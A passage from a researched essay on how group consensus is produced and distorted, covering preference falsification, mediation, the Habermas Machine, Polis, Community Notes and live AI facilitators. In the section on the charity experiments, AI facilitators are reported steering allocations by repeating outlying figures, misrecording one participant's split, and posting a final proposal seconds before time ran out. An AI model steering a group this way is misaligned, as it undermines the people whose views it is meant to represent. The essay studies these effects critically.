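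In an invented example, the ten members of a committee follow that rule when deciding whether to object to a draft statement. Six dislike the draft, with x at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55, and the other four are content with it, at 0.2. The chair asks whether anyone objects. If nobody expects an objection, S is 0, nobody's x is above 1, and the draft passes unanimously. But if the member at 0.6 arrives late, doesn't know the others' views, and objects, S rises to 0.1, which is enough for the member at 0.95 to object too. Those two objections lead the member at 0.85 to object, followed in turn by the members at 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. Six of the ten end up objecting to a draft that all ten would otherwise have approved, although no one has changed their mind about it.

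Kuran built the model for whole countries, where one person's stand has almost no effect on the outcome. In a group of three, a single refusal can prevent consensus. The last objector therefore has more reason to hold out than Kuran's citizens do, but also risks being blamed for preventing agreement. The reason to hold out may sometimes outweigh the risk of blame. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in a study that Spada and Vreeland cite, found that women had much less voice than men in group discussions, except where there were many women or where groups with few women had to decide unanimously.

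Historical examples show what people privately thought only afterwards, if at all, so they cannot really test the theory. Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) report a more direct test at the University of California, Berkeley, in which people voted on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Compared with anonymous voting, public voting reduced support for the socially stigmatised option and nearly doubled abstention. In a third arrangement, voters chose a threshold that determined whether and when their votes became visible. This removed both distortions and still disclosed a third of the individual votes.

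The increase in abstentions shows the risk of taking silence as assent. Resnick's test for rough consensus, a lack of disagreement, works only if people who disagree are willing to speak. At Berkeley, some people abstained only because others could see their votes, and a chair who counted abstainers as content would have included them.

People also stay silent because they have not followed the discussion. Arnstein reports a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, about six playgrounds for a neighbourhood that was half black and half white. When black representatives asked why four of the six were going to the white half, an official gave a long technical answer about costs per square foot. Most residents plainly did not understand the answer, but they endorsed the plan anyway. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer division.

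Secrecy also has a drawback. Brennan and Pettit argue in *Unveiling the Vote* that people who vote openly have to answer for their choices, and so have a reason to vote in ways they can defend in discussion, which is close to the purpose of deliberation. They accept that bribery, intimidation and blackmail count against open voting, but think many societies can now avoid them without secrecy. The Berkeley result is a problem for their argument, because stigma alone was enough to change the votes.

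### Pleasant processes that disarm objectors

Arnstein arranged her cases on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how much power citizens have over the result. From the bottom, the rungs are manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. She used "manipulation" to mean placing people on powerless committees to "educate" them or engineer their support. She thought therapy might deserve the lowest place, because it treats a complaint as a symptom. In her example, a hospital doctor in Pennsylvania sent a father home with his seriously ill baby, who died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to its child-care sessions for parents instead of investigating the hospital.

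Arnstein's ladder measures how much power participants have, whereas the philosophers' definitions describe how influence works. An assembly that only advises can rank no higher than placation, however scrupulous its facilitator, and a chair can still steer residents who fully control a budget. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said there might be 150 rungs in real life.

In *Controlling Processes*, the anthropologist Laura Nader (1997) argues that after the rights movements of the 1960s, American institutions turned from justice towards what she calls coercive harmony. Courts and officials sent disputes to mediators, sometimes compulsorily, and came to treat confrontation as uncivilised. Control belongs to whoever defines the problem and decides how people may talk about it. Nader draws on Trina Grillo, a law professor and mediator, who wrote in 1991 that mandatory mediation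 suppressed anger, especially women's, and limited discussion of fault and of the past. A wife who may not bring up what her husband did last year has lost much of her case, even if the mediator is kind. Nader found the same habits in negotiations over international rivers, where "toxic poisoning" became a "perception of toxic poisoning" and the stronger parties were the ones who preferred to negotiate.

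Nader did not think harmony always serves the powerful. In the Zapotec villages of Oaxaca, Mexico, where she did fieldwork from 1957 to 1969, people used a show of harmony to keep the state out of their affairs. But her evidence comes from history and observation, and she does not compare the outcomes similar people got from mediation and from court.

Davidheiser (2006), in *Harmony, Peacemaking, and Power*, replies to Nader with two and a half years of fieldwork in The Gambia. Some of it supports Nader, since mediators in 33 marital disputes urged wives to be patient more often than they urged husbands. But wives often asked for mediation themselves, and received money, household goods and promises of better treatment. In one type of family gathering, the mediators blamed the husband in 67% of the cases he observed. Davidheiser argues that women would not have turned to mediation if it had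 not helped them. The courts were distant, expensive and unlikely to do much, which weakens this argument.

These mediators were far from neutral. One told a friend he would stop helping him with money unless the friend treated his wife better. This is agreement through pressure on behalf of the weaker party, and many people will approve of it. Davidheiser adds that an impartial mediator may benefit the powerful by leaving things as they are.

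### What impartial facilitators achieve

Practitioners can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that people also influence each other in groups without a facilitator, because confident people talk more and others go along with them. Spada and Vreeland review several studies in which participants shifted towards their group's majority. Professional facilitators are supposed to counteract this without adding their own opinions. American mediation largely rests on the mediator's neutrality and the parties' freedom to reach their own settlement. Moderators of Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups, are told to be neutral and not to force consensus.

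There is some evidence that this works. The Yale experiment also randomly assigned some groups a rule that everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, with a time limit on each turn. In the first discussion, the rule raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points, whichever script the moderator read. It had no clear effect in the second discussion, perhaps because almost nobody held the minority view. In another experiment that Spada and Vreeland describe, whether moderators were active or passive made no robust difference to participants' policy views, as long as the moderators kept their own views to themselves.

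The largest test was in Tanzania, where Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to discuss what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. Discussion changed opinions, for example by raising support for selling the gas abroad over subsidising fuel at home. The researchers found no evidence that facilitators or fellow participants had contaminated the results, so the large effects in São Tomé are not inevitable.

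A 2008 study by Pierce, Neeley and Budziak found that neutral moderators make participants more likely to regard a procedure as fair. This evidence is less useful here because people who have been steered may think so too. These experiments also do not isolate the effect of training or of a written code.

Rules for facilitators cover their opinions on the issue more than any preference for agreement. Unmoderated groups in laboratories tend to move towards extremes, while groups in Deliberative Polls do not. Spada and Vreeland wonder whether the moderators are the reason, since many have trained in conflict resolution and want everyone to enjoy the day. No one has shown this, but a facilitator could fully obey a rule against taking sides and still keep a group from moving towards extremes.

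### From one room to thousands

Some of these mechanisms depend on a human facilitator. An AI facilitator cannot nod or frown in a typed discussion, and it has no friendship to withdraw. It also has no power over anyone's funding unless a sponsor gives it some. But it can choose the question, the wording and when to ask for objections, and participants can still feel pressure not to disappoint one another. It could also apply a speaking rule without tiring or making exceptions for important people.

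The larger difference is scale. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random, partly so that their biases offset one another. Suppose that each of 100 facilitators typically shifts the vote in one room by 10 points, in a direction unrelated to the others. The average shift across all the rooms will typically be about 10/√100, or 1 point. If a single model with a constant 10-point lean runs all 100 rooms, the average shift is 10 points, and random assignment does not reduce it. The Yale experiment was a small version of this, since its twelve moderators read from shared scripts and Spada and Vreeland found no differences between moderators.

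Human biases do not cancel completely either. Most of the facilitators Mansbridge and colleagues studied preferred consensus. If most facilitators in general do, hiring more of them will not average out that preference. And if a model that seeks agreement pushes some groups towards flood relief and others towards malaria, the average split across a thousand groups could look normal even though the model had steered every group.

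## How AI systems find or write statements that people will endorse

Some AI systems look for agreement in written opinions, without hosting a conversation. They either write a new statement that participants are likely to accept or search the participants' own statements for one that most of them accept. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper about AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, contrasts a leading example of each approach. The Habermas Machine distils a group's opinions into a single statement, while Polis maps the disagreement.

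Polis can only rank statements that people have posted, but the Habermas Machine can draft as many as its operators will pay for. Each extra draft increases the chance of finding a real compromise that no participant had thought of, but also the chance of finding wording that people approve of because it commits nobody to anything.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, present the Habermas Machine, which they built at Google DeepMind. They named it after Habermas because he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system works like a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then proposes terms that all of them might accept. Participants never speak to one another. For each question, the procedure takes about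 15 minutes:

1. Up to five participants receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model, the reward model, reads one participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates. It does the same for every participant.
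4. The software holds an election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the drafting and the election so that participants have several winners to compare.
5. Participants rate and rank these statements themselves. Their votes select one, and each participant privately writes a critique of it.
6. The system drafts and selects new statements, using the critiques as well as the opinions and the first winner. Participants vote again, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

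The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of statements taken from earlier participants' rankings. The model gives each statement a score, r, for each person. The chance that the person prefers statement a to statement b is 1/(1 + e^(r_b − r_a)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for a means about 73%.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by counting how many voters rank one above the other. A statement that wins all its comparisons wins the election. Sometimes no statement does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, each of which is only as strong as its narrowest victory. A statement wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. Near-copies do not split the vote under this method, which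 is useful when a single model has written all the candidates.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. The simulated election raised endorsement the most, according to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 follow-up. Much of the system's success therefore comes from picking statements by predicted approval, which is the kind of optimisation that Goodhart's law applies to.

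### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator. The mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for those statements being longer. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

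The machine did modestly better than amateur human mediators, and it took seconds rather than several minutes. A professional mediator might have done better, though not nearly as quickly.

Critiques improved the statements. In the three main sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. People may prefer a text simply because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored them when drafting some of the revisions. Participants still ranked the revisions that used the critiques above those that ignored them.

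Participants' views also converged. Before and after the session, they rated a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and the share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Clever drafting of the group statement cannot fully explain this, because participants rated a separate position whose wording stayed the same.

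It is less clear why the group statements increased agreement. In another 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not rise. The group statements may have set out the reasons more clearly, or they may have shown people where the group stood and so encouraged them to conform. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect is probably not specific to AI.

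Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds. In 67% of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a third of rounds, people preferred the group's text without reporting that they had moved towards it. Either a good synthesis or agreeable wording that nobody examined closely would have this effect.

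To find out whether the machine favoured majorities, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, on a scale where 0 matches the majority's typical opinion and 1 matches the minority's. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The machine did not simply side with the majority, although participants' own views shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The positions on the line are only a rough guide, since their correlation with participants' own ratings was 0.64. They also measure which way a text leans, but not whether it includes the minority's best argument.

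The researchers then tested whether slanted statements changed people's minds. For each group, they calculated what share of the statements it saw were on the majority's side of the group's median opinion. Groups with a larger share did not move significantly further towards the majority.

Tessler and colleagues ran a similar test in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population. They found some evidence that opinion had shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%. A political lean in the model could produce this pattern, but so could good arguments that pointed the same way in every group. They found no significant link between how often a group's statements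 leaned towards a position and how many of its members adopted that position.

This evidence is reassuring but fairly weak. The estimated link in the assembly was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with values from about −0.03 to 0.25. Because the test compares groups, it would miss a lean that was the same in all of them. It would also fail to detect a statement that avoids the hardest part of a dispute, because such a statement can sit exactly in the middle.

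### Averages, rankings and vague statements

An earlier version of the system chose statements by predicted scores instead of rankings. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, combined the scores with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns the welfare of individuals into one figure for the group:

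W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u is each person's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much extra weight goes to those who agree least. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average of the scores. As α approaches 1, W approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score.

On questions that divided the group, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with 41% of the time when it chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement out of 16, and 32% of the time without this selection. The statements also reflected the opinions of each group's members. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the resulting statement about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale.

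In an invented example, five neighbours score three statements about their high street from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Scores | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest | Head-to-head votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the high street to cars on Saturdays" | 7, 7, 6, 2, 1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1 | Beats both others 3–2 |
| "Keep the high street open to cars every day" | 1, 1, 2, 7, 7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1 | Loses to both others 3–2 |
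| "Our high street should be safe, lively and easy to reach" | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 | Beats "keep open" 3–2, loses to "close" 3–2 |

The vague statement wins under all three welfare functions, even though it is nobody's first choice and leaves the question of cars unresolved. The Schulze method selects the Saturday closure because three of the five neighbours prefer it to both alternatives.

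People can also gain by exaggerating their scores. If the first neighbour gives the vague statement 1 instead of 5, its average falls to 4.2 and the closure wins. With rankings, this exaggeration has no effect because she already ranks the closure above the vague statement. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues explain that welfare functions may be easier to exploit because they rely on the doubtful assumption that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's.

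But rankings don't measure how strongly people feel. The closure would still win if the two opponents depended on Saturday deliveries and the three supporters barely cared. An organiser who needs a text that everyone can accept has a reason to use the average or the lowest score and tolerate some vagueness. One who needs a decision would do better to use head-to-head votes, provided the result is reported as a 3–2 split and not as the group's view. Bakker and colleagues warned that someone might present a machine-written consensus as unanimous when it was not.

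A voting rule can only choose from the statements on the ballot. If all 16 of the language model's candidates are versions of "safe, lively and easy to reach", the average, the lowest score and the Schulze method may pick different versions, but the winning statement will not mention cars. According to the follow-up, the 2024 system had no special mechanism to ensure variety beyond rejecting exact duplicates.

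In 2022, Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate statements selected using three different welfare functions, and found no reliable difference in the average or lowest rating. They suggest that choosing by the average had already raised the lowest scores, so the functions tended to select similar statements. A narrow range of candidates may also help to explain this odd result.

Training can narrow the range further. If engineers train a drafting model on the statements that people agreed with most, and vague statements win the most agreement, the model will learn to be vague. Bakker and colleagues tried to avoid this by training on statements rated highly for quality, and deliberately did not use the agreement ratings at this stage. But they note that people may rate quality according to how much they agree, which would bring back some of the problem.

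One of their examples, chosen at random, shows how a group statement can leave out what people asked for. Three people gave opinions on whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, citing pollution, fuel and road deaths. Another wanted lower limits in built-up areas but not on faster roads, and the third thought the limits were mainly fine. The machine's statement began, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then called for stricter enforcement near schools and for educating people about the effects of fast driving on fuel efficiency and pollution. Two of the three had asked for a lower limit somewhere, but the statement doesn't propose one, and it mentions the first person's concerns about pollution and fuel only as topics for public education.

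That is a single statement from a 2022 model. The 2024 statements were informative in groups of up to five, but according to the follow-up, the same method might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance" in much larger groups. If each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting a specific commitment, the chance that everyone accepts it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in a group of five and 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, in a group of a hundred. Group size alone does not lower average endorsement, but larger groups usually contain a wider range of views, so any specific statement gives people more to object to.

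Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in stages. People could check each stage, but they could hardly check a summary of a thousand opinions. If each stage softens the wording a little, though, the final text could still be very soft.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis collects statements from people and does not draft its own. Participants post short comments in response to an organiser's prompt, see other people's comments one at a time, and vote to agree, disagree or pass (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). Taiwan has used the platform to deliberate on the regulation of Uber, among other subjects.

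The software records each vote as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass, and fills the gaps with the comment's average vote. It then reduces this table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and divides the map into between two and five clusters. For each cluster, it estimates the probability that a member would agree with a given comment:

P = (A + 1)/(N + 2)

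A is the number of people in the cluster who agreed with the comment, and N is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. Multiplying the estimates for all the clusters gives the comment's consensus score.

This is a bridging score, because it ranks statements by their support across groups that usually disagree. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, compare it with the score used by Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya. Remesh takes the lowest approval rate in any group. The second and third rows below adapt an example of theirs, in which 100 people fall into clusters of 70 and 30 and everyone votes:

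| Comment's supporters | Larger cluster (70) | Smaller cluster (30) | Polis score | Lowest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole larger cluster and nobody else | 70 | 0 | 71/72 × 1/32 = 0.03 | 0 |
| The same proportion of each cluster | 42 | 18 | 43/72 × 19/32 = 0.35 | 0.60 |
| The same number from each cluster | 30 | 30 | 31/72 × 31/32 = 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Nearly everyone, because it is a platitude | 67 | 29 | 68/72 × 30/32 = 0.89 | 0.96 |

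The comment in the first row has 70 supporters, more than either of the next two, but its score is close to zero. Polis's designers intended this because they wanted to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. The second and third comments have 60 supporters each, but the two scores rank them in opposite orders. With two clusters of fixed size, the Polis score mainly reflects how many pairs of supporters come from different clusters. The third comment has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs, and the second has 42 × 18 = 756. A reader who saw only the Polis score would not know that most of the larger cluster rejected the third comment.

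The platitude ranks first on both scores, so choosing among human comments does not prevent blandness. Hardly anyone can vote against it, as with the show of hands on health clinics in New Haven. But Polis also reports the comments that most clearly distinguish the clusters, so an organiser can see what the platitude leaves out. A group statement can also list the group's disagreements, although a system that selects for endorsement will keep that list only if participants like it.

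The Polis score can also vary significantly with how the software groups participants, as the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, acknowledges on its page *Group Informed Consensus*. Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead of one. Each comment divides the participants into those who approve of it and those who do not, and a comment's score is the average of how well it bridges all these divisions. In their tests, scores of this kind were considerably more stable than Polis's when votes were missing, which is normal on a platform where most people see only a fraction of the comments.

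### Bridging in Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies the same idea to fact-checking. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. Plurality's *Augmented Deliberation*, a chapter from an online book about technology and democracy, explains that the software places raters on a single spectrum of opinion, which in practice mostly runs from left to right. The software then divides the support for each note into a part that the raters' positions explain and a part that they do not. X publishes a note only if the unexplained part is high enough.

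Suppose a note has 90 left-wing raters and 10 right-wing ones, and that 90% of the left-wing raters and 10% of the right-wing ones find it helpful. Its overall approval is 82%. Another note with the same raters has 60% approval from each side, and so 60% overall. In a simplified version of the method that gives both sides equal weight, the first note scores (90 + 10)/2 = 50 and the second scores 60. If the threshold were 55, X would publish only the second note.

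Plurality calls the part of a note's ratings that viewpoint does not explain "objective quality", but that label overstates what is measured. It measures support across the spectrum of viewpoints, and an accurate note can lack that support if one side dislikes the facts. The pursuit of agreement then doesn't make the note's wording bland, but stops it from ever appearing under the post, and most readers will not know that anyone wrote a correction.

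### Where each design can steer

All these systems depend on someone's choice of subject. In the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 written by the researchers, who then cut the list to about 5,500, partly to avoid provoking offensive answers. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects to the machine's emphasis on agreement and argues that generating questions this way lets the AI system define the political agenda. The claim about the agenda is too strong for an experiment that needed a wide range of topics and whose questions people had vetted. But the choice of question would be a real problem if a council used the machine. If the council asked only whether to close the high street on Saturdays, residents who cared more about bus fares would have to bring them up in their answers, and the system might treat them as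 a digression.

On Polis, organisers can post the first comments. Small and colleagues explain that these seed comments set the tone and give early participants something to vote on. The seed comments can also determine which disagreements the software finds. If they are all about parking, the first map will sort people by their opinions on parking, even if the deeper division is between tenants and shopkeepers. Participants can correct this by adding comments, unless the organiser has chosen strict moderation, which holds back every new comment until a moderator accepts it.

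The order of the comments matters too, because few people vote on all of them. Polis picks the next comment at random, but with weights proportional to

[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3−N/5))]²

In this formula, a is the estimated share of voters who agree with the comment, p is the share who pass, E measures how much the comment helps to place people on the map, and N is its number of votes. If all else is equal, a comment with twice the agreement of another is four times as likely to appear. The last term gives new comments a large temporary advantage, so even an unpopular comment gets some early votes. After that, participants see popular comments more often than unpopular ones, and may overestimate how much people agree.

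Participants may see results while they are still voting. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* accepts that observers can reasonably ask whether Polis surveys opinion or develops consensus. The organisation's guide for organisers discusses "the danger of engineering false consensus".

In the Habermas Machine, a wrong prediction can change the result before participants see any statements. The third neighbour in the high street example scores the Saturday closure 6 and the vague statement 5. If the reward model predicts a score of 4 for the closure, the vague statement beats it 3–2 and wins the simulated election. The neighbours cannot then vote for the closure unless it is among the statements they see, though any of them can ask for it in a critique.

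In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. These people could lose influence even with an equal vote in the simulated election, because the system would often cast their vote wrongly.

Participants can also steer these systems. The Habermas Machine relies on them to write what they really think, and according to the follow-up, people who use it repeatedly may learn to shift the result by misstating their opinions. On Polis, a small united group can block a comment, and the software cannot tell whether the group is a neglected minority or people coordinating their votes. Suppose that 15 people join the 100 in the earlier example, vote alike on everything, and end up in their own cluster. If they all reject the comment that had 30 supporters in each of the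 other clusters, its score is multiplied by (0 + 1)/(15 + 2) and falls from 0.42 to about 0.02.

Community Notes is harder to block in this way, because a rater's influence depends on a position the software infers from their past ratings. But a group could still exploit this by spending months rating notes as people on the right do, and then supporting a left-wing note, which would appear to have support from both sides.

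## How summaries and live AI facilitation change what a group decides

A summary can steer a group even if every sentence in it is accurate. Whoever writes it chooses which points to include and which to put first. Rewording a remark can also make a passing thought sound like a proposal. If the summary repeats a figure that one person mentioned, other people's estimates may shift towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

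Suppose Ana suggests 60 for flood relief and Ben and Chloe each suggest 20, for an average of 33. Suppose also that each of them moves a quarter of the way towards any figure the facilitator repeats. If the facilitator repeats Ana's 60, Ben and Chloe move to 30 and the average rises to 40. If the facilitator repeats Ben's 20, Ana moves to 50 and the average falls to 30. In both cases the gap between Ana and the others shrinks from 40 to 30, so a measure of agreement would be the same whichever figure the facilitator repeated. If everyone moves a share k of the way towards a repeated figure a, the group's average m shifts by k(a − m), so the shift is largest when the facilitator repeats an outlier.

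Parisi and colleagues published transcripts in which AI facilitators do this. In one, three people identified only by animal names were dividing money between two animal charities and a fund that houses orphans. Bear had given the orphans 20%. Alligator had given them nothing, but was happy to change. The facilitator set out both splits and said that the group clearly preferred animals. Bear then offered to drop the orphans' share. The facilitator proposed a split of 50%, 50% and 0%, but also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small sum for the orphans. Nobody did, and the group agreed to give the orphans nothing about two minutes after Bear first gave a figure.

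In another transcript, the facilitator asked for figures in the order rainforest, children, Sudan. Swan wanted 20% for the rainforest and 40% for each of the others, but typed "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest. The facilitator still counted 40 for the rainforest and 20 for Sudan. Its final proposal gave the rainforest 21% and Sudan 45%, whereas the figures Swan intended would have produced about 14% and 52%. It posted this proposal four seconds before time ran out, so Swan had no chance to correct it.

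### The charity experiments

The transcripts come from two experiments that Parisi and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind in November 2025, with 879 participants. Each group of three did the charity task three times, with a different arrangement each time, in random order.

In the first experiment, 68 groups tried three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. These were small, fast models, far less capable than today's. Their prompts contained little more than an instruction to help the group explore its options and move towards consensus on exact figures.

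In the second experiment, 225 groups each had one discussion without a facilitator and two with Gemini. In one of the Gemini discussions, it summarised views and pointed out common ground, but was told not to suggest figures or ideas of its own. In the other, it looked for six problems, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons, and stepped in when it found one. The researchers called this style "principles-based".

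Even careful instructions can be slanted. The sample remarks for the summarising facilitator included "it seems like everyone wants to help people over planet". The participants were choosing between humanitarian and environmental charities, so this would be a fair summary of some groups, but it takes a side if even one member disagrees.

Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus in either experiment. In the second, the consensus score rose by 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summarising one and 7.1 with the principles-based one. But the groups had little room to improve, because they started at about 88 out of 100, whereas Ana, Ben and Chloe started at 38. The median group without a facilitator finished at 100. Members also had the same information about the charities and a reward for agreeing, so the result is weak evidence about groups with real conflicts of interest.

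### How far the money moved

The facilitators changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less from groups with the principles-based facilitator than from groups without one, and 3.8 points less from groups with the summarising facilitator. The average charity received a third of the money in its round, so a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of a typical share. If every group in the second experiment had used the principles-based facilitator, the Global Fund for Women would have lost roughly $115 of the $6,281 the experiment paid out. The partisan moderators at Yale shifted votes by about 20 points, but they openly argued for one side.

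It is surprising that the larger shift came from the principles-based facilitator, because its instructions told it to question hasty agreement.

The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. They compared nine charities under two facilitators, and about one of the 18 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. This is unlikely to explain the two results, which both had p-values below 0.001. A greater concern is that members of a group usually finish with nearly the same split. If the test treated a group's three members as independent, it overstated the certainty, and a p-value just under 0.001 could rise to about 0.06.

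Both shifts also depend on the same comparison groups. Each group discussed each charity only once, so about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women without a facilitator. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to it, both facilitators would appear to have cost it money. The effect is probably real, but it needs a replication that also accounts for what participants wanted before they talked.

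In a weaker example from the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave relatively more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups without a facilitator did. Every group in that experiment had a facilitator, so the groups without one came from the second experiment, which had different participants.

Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often restated one person's split and so made an outlying proposal seem more legitimate. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which supports this conclusion. The formula k(a − m) predicts this pattern, because outliers are further from the average when opinions are more spread out. But it doesn't explain why the women's charity lost money. If the facilitators had repeated high and low figures equally often, the effects would largely have cancelled out across 75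 groups. Either low figures were more common for this charity, the facilitators repeated them more often, or there was another cause.

### Preference, inclusion and trust

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator, and those who cared most about the outcome were the least likely to prefer having none. People who chose the summarising facilitator most often mentioned structure (141 comments), followed by inclusivity (90). Those who chose the principles-based one most often mentioned its questions (134), followed by inclusivity (106). The paper's abstract calls inclusivity their primary reason, which is true only if the two sets of comments are combined.

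Facilitation did not make participation more equal. The variance in the number of messages each member sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the principles-based one, differences well within the margin of error. Groups sent about 14 messages per discussion with a facilitator and 15 without. The summarising facilitator wrote 186 words per discussion, more than the three members' combined 128. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as much as its group, yet participants liked it and the similarly wordy Gemini better than the briefer Haiku.

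Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence for an illusion is limited. After each discussion, participants rated how far they had felt heard. The average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. Only people who preferred a facilitator described feeling more included, and they did so in their comments. Some of them may have been right, because counting messages does not measure influence. If a facilitator repeats a quiet member's only remark and the others then consider it, that member has gained influence without sending another message.

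The claim about trust has less support. According to their abstract, Parisi and colleagues found that participants "reported greater trust in the process" under the same conditions in which facilitators influenced the outcome. The questionnaire had no question about trust. The closest questions were whether participants were comfortable with the AI mediator and whether it made the discussion more productive. Participants answered these only after discussions with AI, so there is nothing to compare the answers with. Average ratings of satisfaction and of how well the group worked together were 4.4 or 4.5 in all three arrangements. The experiment therefore shows that people preferred facilitation, but not that they trusted the process more.

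The study also does not show whether a skilled human facilitator would have done better. The researchers did not include human facilitators because people rarely hire one for a five-minute meeting. A longer discussion could weaken an anchor by giving people time to question it, or strengthen it through repetition.

A live AI system can also look for missing arguments and add them to a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments with such a bot in chatrooms. The bot significantly widened the range of arguments, and telling participants it was an AI made no significant difference. Such a bot might have brought up mosquito nets when Ben had no chance to. It could also steer people, since it has to decide which missing arguments are worth adding.

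### Minority views in AI summaries

When a thousand people send in written opinions, an official may read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on writing such summaries. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions, then asked another 4,500 people to write their opinion and rate a summary. They used those ratings to train a small model that predicts how well a summary represents a given person's view.

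To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. For every model, people who said it did got lower representation scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI had changed people's lives. A gap of 0.08 equals about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale that the human raters used. Across all ten original questions, opinions that software identified as unusual scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, while randomly chosen opinions scored 0.001 lower.

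The gap seems real, but it is harder to say whether it is unfair. If one person in ten holds a view and the summary gives that view a tenth of its space, those people will find less of their opinion in the summary than the majority will. This may explain some of the gap. The scoring model is also imperfect, and its scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48. But the number of people who make a point can be a poor guide to whether an official needs to know it. If one resident in a thousand points out that a bridge cannot carry lorries, a plan to send lorries over it should change.

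The evidence that input order affects summaries is weaker than some accounts suggest. When the study's researchers tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, they found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or the end. The introduction still lists "order bias" among the findings, and Enríquez and colleagues cite the study as showing that summaries are sensitive to the order in which the model receives the opinions. The test would not detect every effect of order, however. A summary might represent early and late comments equally well and still open with a different theme if someone shuffled the list.

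The order in which people see comments may also affect how fair a process feels. Enríquez and colleagues describe a study in which people felt better represented when they saw comments similar to their own view before different ones.

### Consensus statements between rounds

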